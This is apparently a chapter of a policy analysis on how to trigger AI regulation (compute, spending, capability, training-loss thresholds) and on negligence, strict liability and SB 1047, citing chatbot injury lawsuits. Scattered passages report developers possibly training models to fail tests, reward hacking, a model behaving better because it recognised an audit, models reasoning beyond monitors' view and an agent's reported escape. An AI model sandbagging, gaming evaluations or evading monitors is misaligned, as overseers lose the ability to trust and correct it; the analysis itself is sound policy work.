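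A spending trigger would also avoid some disputes over how to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether operations count twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether they count at all when a model keeps learning after release. In their hardest example, a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Officials would have to decide whether the law also covers the successor, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. Two states with the same compute threshold could decide differently. Under a spending trigger, the question would not arise because the same company built both models.

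Duties on a company can also cover activities that are not tied to a particular model, such as protecting secret training methods or watching for employees who might sabotage internal safety systems.

A spending trigger is also open-textured, because someone must decide which spending counts. An engineer may divide her week between frontier research and a customer's chatbot, and a company near the threshold would be tempted to classify all her time as customer service. But accountants and tax inspectors already deal with questions like this, and few companies would be near the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

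The state laws instead apply their $500 million revenue test on top of the 10^26 threshold, so it can only reduce the number of developers that owe the main duties. A company with $50 billion in revenue that trained every model with 9 × 10^25 operations would owe nothing, whereas a spending trigger would cover it. The revenue test is at least easy to apply. California counts revenue from the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, so a developer knows before training whether it meets the test and cannot change the result by moving sales to a subsidiary.

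The case for exempting smaller companies is mostly that writing a safety framework takes about the same legal and engineering work whatever the company's size. If that work costs $5 million a year, it takes 1% of revenue at a company on the $500 million threshold and 25% at a start-up with revenue of $20 million. A size test also makes a lower compute threshold easier to defend, because start-ups remain exempt even if cheaper computing lets them cross it. Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a 10^25 compute threshold for large developers, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's disclosures.

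Critics of a revenue threshold can object that a small company could build a dangerous model, and the efficiency estimates given earlier support this objection. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today, an equally capable model would cost about $2.8 million in two years at a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, or about $28 million at the slower 1.9-fold gain. A company with revenue far below the threshold could afford either, provided it had the methods.

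Ball and Ramakrishnan have a partial answer, because they want regulation chiefly to help the public and officials understand new risks. Large developers will usually encounter those risks first, so by the time a small company catches up, officials should have had two years to study the same abilities elsewhere. But the small company would still have no duty under the regulation. It may well also be judgment proof in Shavell's sense, and in that case the exemption would cover the companies that have least to fear from a lawsuit.

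A small company can also be at the frontier. A young laboratory might raise billions from investors and spend them on training before it has anything to sell. The revenue test would exempt it, but a test of research spending would not, so spending is the better measure of size for this purpose.

### Choosing a threshold for its purpose

Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked for expert advice on frontier AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, treats thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It distinguishes thresholds based on the cost of computing from those based on a model's downstream impact, such as how many people use it. It advises policymakers to decide what outcome they want before choosing a measure that suits it. A law might need different thresholds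 for disclosure, outside assessment and the reporting of harmful incidents.

Whether user numbers make a good threshold depends on the duty they trigger. They suit a duty to report incidents, since a fault that harms one user in a million will harm a hundred people if the model has 100 million users and probably nobody if it has ten thousand. They are a poor way to decide which models to test for help with biological weapons, because a single user may be enough to cause the harm. They also can't trigger a duty that begins before release, when the model has no public users to count.

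Bommasani and colleagues also recommend that lawmakers provide a way to replace the measure as well as update the number. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which is on their March 2025 list of notable frontier models, shows why that could be necessary. It has 32 billion parameters. Even if Alibaba had trained it on 50 trillion tokens, a very large amount for a model of that size, the usual formula would give 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. A regulator who could change only the number would have to lower the American threshold more than tenfold to cover this model, and would then also cover a great many weaker ones.

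### A line that moves with the largest model

Lawmakers could keep using training compute but set the threshold relative to the largest model at the time. Kumar and Manning compared relative thresholds with fixed ones. They estimated how much computing power would be available for AI, then divided the share used for training among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The number of models above every fixed threshold they examined was forecast to grow at an accelerating rate, while the median forecast for the relative thresholds stayed roughly constant from year to year.

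They expressed the distance from the largest model in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The middle column below gives each threshold for a year in which training the largest model takes 10^27 operations.

| Covers models within | Line if the largest takes 10^27 | Median number covered a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 3.2 × 10^26 | about 7 |
| 1.0 order of magnitude | 10^26 | about 15 |
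| 1.5 orders of magnitude | 3.2 × 10^25 | 21–22 |

These medians are very uncertain. Still, an agency could plan its staffing for about fifteen models a year, which would be hard under a fixed threshold that might cover hundreds by the end of the decade.

A developer, however, would find a relative threshold harder to apply than a fixed one, because it depends on how much compute its rivals use, which they keep secret. A regulator could solve this by collecting compute totals in confidence and announcing a threshold each January that would stay fixed for the rest of the year.

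One very large training run could also distort a relative threshold. If a company trained a model with 10^28 operations, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest model's compute would jump from 10^26 to 10^27. New models between those figures would no longer be covered, although they would be no safer than before. Relative thresholds keep the number of regulated models manageable, but because they still measure compute, they would miss efficient, capable models such as QwQ-32B, which falls below all three thresholds in the table.

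### Measured capability

The most direct trigger would be the dangerous ability itself. In one test described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Some developers already use such abilities as triggers in their safety frameworks. They specify in advance which abilities would create intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. The May version of SB 1047 used a looser capability test, which compared a model's performance with that of models above the compute threshold.

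Nobody can run a trial with novices until there is a model for them to use. Developers can forecast results, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are also hardest to assess. They also raise a problem of circularity. Much of the value of early regulation is in finding out which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. If a company's duties begin only once its model displays a danger described in the statute, the law will not help anyone discover other dangers.

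This is a strong argument against using capability to trigger reporting duties. It is a weaker argument against using capability to trigger expensive precautions, such as guarding a model's parameters against theft by a foreign state. Legislators could use company size to decide who must test and report, and the test results to decide who must take the expensive precautions.

Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a law covers any model that can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. With one attempt per task, it solves 50% and falls below the threshold, but with three independent attempts it solves 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and is covered. A developer who wanted a low score could allow only one attempt, withhold useful software or train the model to fail on the tested subjects. To prevent this, the law would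 have to specify the number of attempts and the tools and time allowed, or let an outside examiner choose them.

Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a test on which every leading model scores close to full marks cannot show how far any model's abilities exceed what it measures. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how, for a time, people could point to particular scores as evidence that models remained below a dangerous level. By early 2026 models were exhausting even the task suite of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

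An index that combines many benchmarks can remain useful for longer than a single benchmark, since its makers can add harder tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known example. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, because the size of each step on the scale depends on modelling assumptions, so a ten-point gain may not mean the same thing at the top as at the bottom. This matters less for a legal trigger, which depends only on whether a model is above or below one score. The greater difficulty is that a revision of the index could move a model across the line without any change to the model, so a statute would have to fix one version or specify who may adopt the next.

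When a model is tested also matters. Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's internal version of the index, according to 机器之心. A model that Anthropic was using only internally in November 2026 scored 186.3. A law that required tests only at release would not have covered the more capable model.

### Pachocki's proposal to limit training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using training loss, which developers can measure earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) called on companies to compare their models by training loss and to use it in shared safety standards. The proposed limits were voluntary, and several OpenAI employees said the essay was not a specific plan. No legislature has enacted a loss threshold.

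Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers then try it on text they have held back and record the probability it gave to each token that actually appeared. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N.

Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 is equivalent to 47%. Loss is also called "log-perplexity", because perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

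These differences look small, but lower loss has generally accompanied broader ability. According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki argues that training loss reflects many abilities in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and may be a sign of abilities nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may introduce new risks.

These proposals are urgent because pretraining loss has recently been falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) compared the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

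Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wanted developers to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. An OpenAI model still unreleased in November already had a loss of 0.732. If loss kept falling at the recent pace, its successors would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months and 0.68 after four, which is less time than a federal agency usually needs to change a regulation.

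Loss per token cannot be compared directly between companies whose models divide text differently. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, with a total loss of 900, a model that divides it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token, while one that divides it into 1,500 has a loss of 0.6. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts avoids this problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble such a set fairly easily.

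### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. The next table gives the figures as 机器之心 reports them, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Losses are comparable only within one company, since each company used its own data.

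| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A limit on loss would therefore rarely stop a weak model, but it could miss strong ones, which is also the more serious fault of the 10^26 threshold.

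The longer history at OpenAI supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had barely better loss than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may affect the comparison. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted most of the company's progress until late 2025. Since then, pretraining has improved quickly again, so the same limit would restrict much more today.

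Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse with little downside. They could change how training winds down, or train the model partly on an objective other than predicting the next token. Customers would not notice, because they don't choose models by their loss. To lower a capability score, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could still be extremely capable.

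An auditor would catch the missing Z. Larsen and colleagues worry more about ambiguous cases, such as a developer that has a plausible technical reason for training its model to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. The two positions are compatible if an auditor can inspect the training data and methods. Without an auditor, Kaplan's objection is hard to answer, because the easiest ways to raise loss are also ordinary engineering choices.

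Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards riskier methods, such as applying much heavier reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for success, and a mistake in one reward can teach the model to chase scores or misbehave. As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. From the smallest pretrained model to the largest, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67.

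This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes. The largest model, Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. The comparison also varies the strength of the pretrained model, so it does not test what happens when a company adds more reinforcement learning to the same model, which is what a limit would encourage. Stronger pretraining is also dangerous because it lets models do more without writing out the reasoning that monitors read, though Kaplan expects better monitoring models to compensate.

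Larsen and colleagues accept much of the criticism but would still welcome the limit. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a lasting slowdown would need other restrictions too. They also warn of an "overhang". Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit prevented companies from using them, and capabilities could jump if a company broke the limit or a rival stole the methods. They think the extra time is probably worth that risk, and that companies could fix flaws in the first standard as they appeared.

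Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would be much harder to satisfy by manipulating one number. But it would lose much of the certainty of a bright-line rule unless companies agreed in advance what to do when the measures conflicted, for example when the index barely moved but AI was doing twice as much of the research. Pachocki did not name anyone to settle such disputes. Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could at least check the figures on models the public never sees.

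## Reasonable care decided by courts: negligence claims against AI developers

In a negligence claim, a court considers whether an AI developer took the care that a reasonable company would have taken in the same circumstances. This is the purest standard in AI law, because courts supply nearly all of its content. It covers both OpenAI and a start-up with one small model, and no legislature had to pass a law for it to cover them. Unlike the measures in the previous section, it does not require anyone to choose a number, an index or a set of test texts before a model appears.

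A plaintiff claiming negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking too little care, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered harm the law compensates. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. To win in negligence, they would have to show that OpenAI owed its users care, that a careful company would have prevented that answer, and that their daughter would then have lived. A judge normally decides whether there is a duty, and a jury decides the rest, including breach, which is the most open-textured element.

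### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to make breach more precise comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and sank. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept him on board. Judge Learned Hand thought this depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner is careless if it omits a precaution for which

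B < P × L.

Economists usually read P as the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of harm, since few precautions remove a risk altogether. Suppose a chatbot's answers about stopping prescription drugs lead to five serious injuries a year, at an average loss of $8 million. A filter that recognises such questions and refers the user to a doctor would cost $3 million a year and prevent half the injuries, averting $20 million of harm, so a reasonable developer would install it. Having a pharmacist review the remaining conversations would cost another $15 million and prevent one more injury, averting only $8 million of harm, so the developer may leave it out.

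These calculations work because the injuries happen often enough to count. Suppose a model might help somebody cause a $100 billion catastrophe, and another month of testing would cost $10 million and halve the chance of that happening. No such catastrophe has ever occurred, and experts' estimates of its probability differ by a factor of a hundred.

| Chance of catastrophe without the testing | Expected harm averted | Does reasonable care require it? |
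|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.5 million | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | No |
| 1 in 5,000 | $10 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | Yes |

Across this range, the expected benefit of the testing runs from one-twentieth of its cost to five times its cost. The result also depends on how the court handles disagreement between experts. If a jury thinks there is an 80% chance that the reassuring expert is right (1 in 100,000) and a 20% chance that the alarming one is (1 in 1,000), the average benefit is $10.4 million, slightly more than the testing costs, so the developer was careless to skip it. But jurors who adopt the more credible expert's figure will clear the developer. Negligence law has no settled way of choosing between these methods, and juries seldom do the arithmetic.

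Courts can avoid the problem when a precaution costs almost nothing. In the second *Wagon Mound* case (1966), a ship's crew had let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where it later caught fire. The Privy Council, then the highest court for Australian appeals, accepted that the chance of a fire was very small. It still held the ship's operator liable, because a reasonable person would have guarded against such a serious loss when stopping the spill would have cost nothing. The principle would help a claimant much more against a developer that ignored a free safeguard than against one that declined to delay a release by six months.

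### Custom, experts, statutes and precedent

Courts have other ways to decide what is reasonable, and industry custom is often the easiest. If every competent developer runs a test, omitting it looks careless, but a weak practice doesn't become reasonable just because every developer adopts it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the American coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up the storm warnings, but hardly any tug owners supplied receivers at the time. Hand, who also wrote this opinion, still held the owners liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device.

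Industry custom can still protect a defendant when the plaintiff offers no contrary evidence. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that began in 2023, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. He had to prove at least negligence. In May 2025 the trial court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including negligence. OpenAI had produced expert evidence that it led the industry in trying to reduce such errors, and Walters had produced no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. The judge also refused to treat releasing a fallible chatbot as negligent in itself, because that would amount to liability without fault.

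*Walters* shows how much negligence claims depend on experts. Few people outside the leading companies know what it would have cost to make a particular model safer, and many of those who know work for the companies or hope to. A plaintiff's lawyer can obtain internal documents through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, but also needs someone to explain them to a jury.

Breach of a statute can replace much of the inquiry into reasonable care. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a defendant that broke a safety law is treated as careless, and the jury doesn't have to decide whether the precaution was reasonable. In California the breach only creates a rebuttable presumption of carelessness. Either way, the legislature's rule sets the standard of care. The plaintiff usually has to belong to the group the statute protects and to have suffered the kind of harm it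 was meant to prevent. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke a law requiring pens for livestock, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The plaintiff lost because Parliament had required the pens to stop disease from spreading. By the same reasoning, a user injured by bad medical advice would gain little from proving that a developer broke a law on catastrophic risk.

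Plaintiffs against AI companies are already using statutes in this way. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a negligence claim based on California's business code. The parents in the epilepsy case argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

Precedent should make the standard more definite over time, but more slowly than the number of lawsuits suggests. One jury's finding that a developer was careless does not bind the next jury, and a settlement binds only the parties. Most of the lasting guidance comes from appeal courts, and a case usually has to go through several years of litigation to reach one.

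### A developer's safety framework as evidence

A developer could show a jury its published safety framework to prove that it had considered the risk and had a system for controlling it. If most of its competitors had similar systems, the framework would also be evidence of custom. *The T.J. Hooper* limits this defence, because a developer can follow its framework and still be careless if the framework omits a cheap and obvious precaution.

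A plaintiff could use the same document to show that the developer foresaw the danger and considered a safeguard feasible. If the developer then skipped the safeguard, it would struggle to argue that no reasonable company would have used it. American courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, but they do not treat every departure from those rules as negligence, since otherwise the company with the strictest rules would face the greatest liability.

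The complaint in *Lines* also alleges negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on a task to protect others must perform it with reasonable care, and may be liable if people relied on it or if careless performance increased the danger. A developer that promised to watch for users planning violence might face such a claim if it did so carelessly. State attorneys general have also quoted OpenAI's promises against it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits in which the attorneys general present the company's unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research as part of a façade of safety.

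All this gives a lawyer reason to recommend a vague framework with few promises. That advice is less attractive where a statute requires a detailed framework or customers demand one. A vague framework also gives the developer less written evidence to show a court that it was careful.

### The suits so far

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* has produced the most law of these cases. Megan Garcia's teenage son Sewell killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that she sued Character Technologies and Google, which had invested heavily in the company, in October 2024. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, lists wrongful death, strict product liability, negligence and negligence per se among the claims.

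In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for a duty based on the company's control over its app. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable and general risk of harm, provided they can control the risk. Conway reasoned that the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app to the public, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. They therefore had to reduce the risk or ensure that there were sufficient precautions.

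Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. The free-speech organisation FIRE argues on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that this analysis was cursory and that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling before trial, and the issue never reached an appeal court. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, but the settlement was not yet final when *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* described the litigation.

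Most of the later suits are against OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. Seven more suits followed in November, according to Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*. One concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. His family alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after an upgrade to the model GPT-4o, as McGuireWoods explains in *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve such cases and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). (Mealey's' *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) counts ten in the initial batch.)

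Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for injuries to third parties. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued in state court over her death, and a second suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns Soelberg's death. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons* while the state case went ahead (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Hagens Berman, the plaintiff's law firm, accurately describes this on its website as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but the motion was about which court should go first, and the judge did not rule on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

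On 13 and 14 October 2026, plaintiffs filed thirteen more complaints against OpenAI. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts will therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel. Those courts could easily reach different answers.

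### What the courts have said about care

Very little of this litigation has reached the question of what a developer should have done.

| Case | Began | Furthest ruling or result known | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | June 2023 | No evidence of negligence | 23 months |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Duty adequately alleged; later settlement | 7 months to the ruling |
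| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | None on reasonable care | Over 15 months so far |
| *Shamblin v. OpenAI* | November 2025 | Coordination with similar cases | 13 months so far |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | December 2025 | No pause for the state case | 4 months to the ruling |

In *Garcia*, one federal trial court applying Florida law ruled that the developer of a chatbot app can owe its users a duty of care. At that stage, Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Conway treated the alleged failures to check users' ages and provide a way to report problems as possible design defects, without deciding that a reasonable company would have fixed them. *Walters* includes a ruling on reasonable care, but it concerns false statements about a person and was based on a lack of evidence. As of early December 2026, no published trial verdict appears to have found that a chatbot developer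 failed to take reasonable care.

One judge has ordered OpenAI to take specific steps, though without finding it negligent. In April 2026 a woman sued the company over an ex-boyfriend who, she alleged, had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her. She said that OpenAI had called her earlier abuse report "extremely serious and troubling" and then done nothing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, the day before she sued. Within days the judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and hand over the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Such an order is as precise as any rule and takes effect before the feared harm occurs, but it applies to only one account.

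The slow pace matters because developers replace models quickly. The coordinated California cases concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. OpenAI introduced that model in May 2024 and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month the judge granted coordination. A jury may eventually decide whether GPT-4o was reasonably safe, but OpenAI will have replaced it several times by then. But if an appeal court held that a chatbot company must respond when a user describes a plan for suicide, the holding would apply to later models too. A finding about how OpenAI tested one version of GPT-4o would be much less useful.

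Observers disagree about how far the plaintiffs will get. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like *Garcia* may offer "false hope". *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. Plaintiffs can take some encouragement from social media litigation, where a Los Angeles judge in 2026 upheld a $6 million verdict for a young woman who said she had become addicted to Meta's and Google's platforms as a child (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide may be harder, because the defence will point to the user's earlier illness and other influences.

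### Weil's case for strict liability

Courts could make AI developers pay for the harm they cause without asking whether they took reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil thinks that courts applying negligence will focus on narrow precautions, such as a missing filter, and will rarely ask whether a company should have trained or released the model at all. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful system reliably safe, a developer might take every reasonable precaution and still impose a large risk on the public. Weil therefore wants courts to treat advanced AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that in American law includes blasting with explosives.

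In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate Calfee and Craswell's model, a developer under strict liability pays for both care and harm, and the total is lowest when it spends $10 million on care. It therefore chooses the efficient amount of care even though no court has worked out what that is, and it also pays for the remaining $5 million of expected harm. Suppose a release would earn the developer $12 million before these costs. Under a predictable negligence standard, it spends $10 million on care, owes nothing for accidents and makes $2 million. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $3 million and doesn't release the model. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes the general point that negligence regulates how carefully people do something, but not how much of it they do.

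The strongest reply is that strict liability can discourage useful releases, because it makes the developer bear the harm it causes without letting it collect all the benefits. In the same example, if customers would have gained $6 million more from the model than they paid for it, society loses $3 million when the developer withholds it. Weil's proposal is most persuasive for risks that are large compared with the benefits the developer can't collect.

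Strict liability alone does not make a developer account for damages larger than it could pay. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident of this kind and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe for which nobody could pay. The catastrophe's expected cost is $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident occurred. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance.

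The proposal conflicts with current law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensatory damages, whereas this award would be a hundred times. A court would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, the same problem that made the Hand formula unworkable, whereas ordinary strict liability leaves that estimate to developers and their insurers. If experts disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred, the right award might be $100 million or $10 billion.

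The "strict product liability" claims in the current suits are a weaker version of the idea, because the plaintiff still has to prove that the product was defective. To decide whether a design is defective, many courts compare its risks with its benefits, much as Hand did. It is also uncertain whether a language model counts as a product, because courts have usually treated software as a service. Conway allowed the claim against Character.AI only where it concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed.

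### From individual injuries to catastrophes

Individual-injury cases can settle legal questions that would matter after a catastrophe, such as whether a developer owes a duty to strangers, whether a user's own decision breaks the chain of causation, and whether internal warnings prove that the company foresaw the harm. Repeated cases also produce information about common failures. After a hundred lawsuits about medical advice, for example, a court would know roughly how often the advice goes wrong and what a better filter costs.

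A court cannot learn from that experience how likely a model is to help somebody make a biological weapon. The relevant precautions also differ. Age checks and crisis hotlines protect vulnerable users but do not stop a foreign state from stealing a model's parameters, so a company could learn from fifty verdicts how to respond to suicidal users without learning how to secure its most capable system.

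The share of harm that is compensated also shrinks as the harm spreads. In November 2026 a California appeal court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over the effects of social media on children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A major cyberattack would likewise cause indirect losses to many organisations beyond the first victim, and some of them would probably be unable to sue. The developer's expected liability would then be less than the total harm, even if the developer could afford to pay for all of it.

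Two pending disputes come closer to catastrophic risk. In one, the attorneys general cite the escape of OpenAI's agent and its attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa has added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. In the other, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer whose model had helped a terrorist would probably make the same argument, so a ruling on it would bear on much larger harms than most of the chatbot cases do.

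## California's SB 1047: reasonable care written into a safety statute

Courts have yet to decide whether an AI developer must protect strangers from crimes that its users commit. In 2024, California legislators tried to settle that question for the most serious crimes. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, including those that someone else caused with a model's help. The legislature passed the bill in late August after ten rounds of amendments (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB1047*, 2024). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect.

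### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The developer had to calculate the cost at the average market price of cloud computing, so a company that owned its chips couldn't stay below the $100 million threshold by counting only electricity.

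Developers of covered models had to guard against "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately or recklessly. The definition ended with a standard, "other grave harms" of comparable severity, and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

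Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut down every copy under its control. It also had to publish a safety and security protocol, its own plan for meeting its duty of reasonable care, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety. The bill did not prescribe particular tests, but the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

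Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. A separate clause banned release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

Some of the procedural duties were bright-line rules. A developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General and 30 days after release to file a statement of compliance. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

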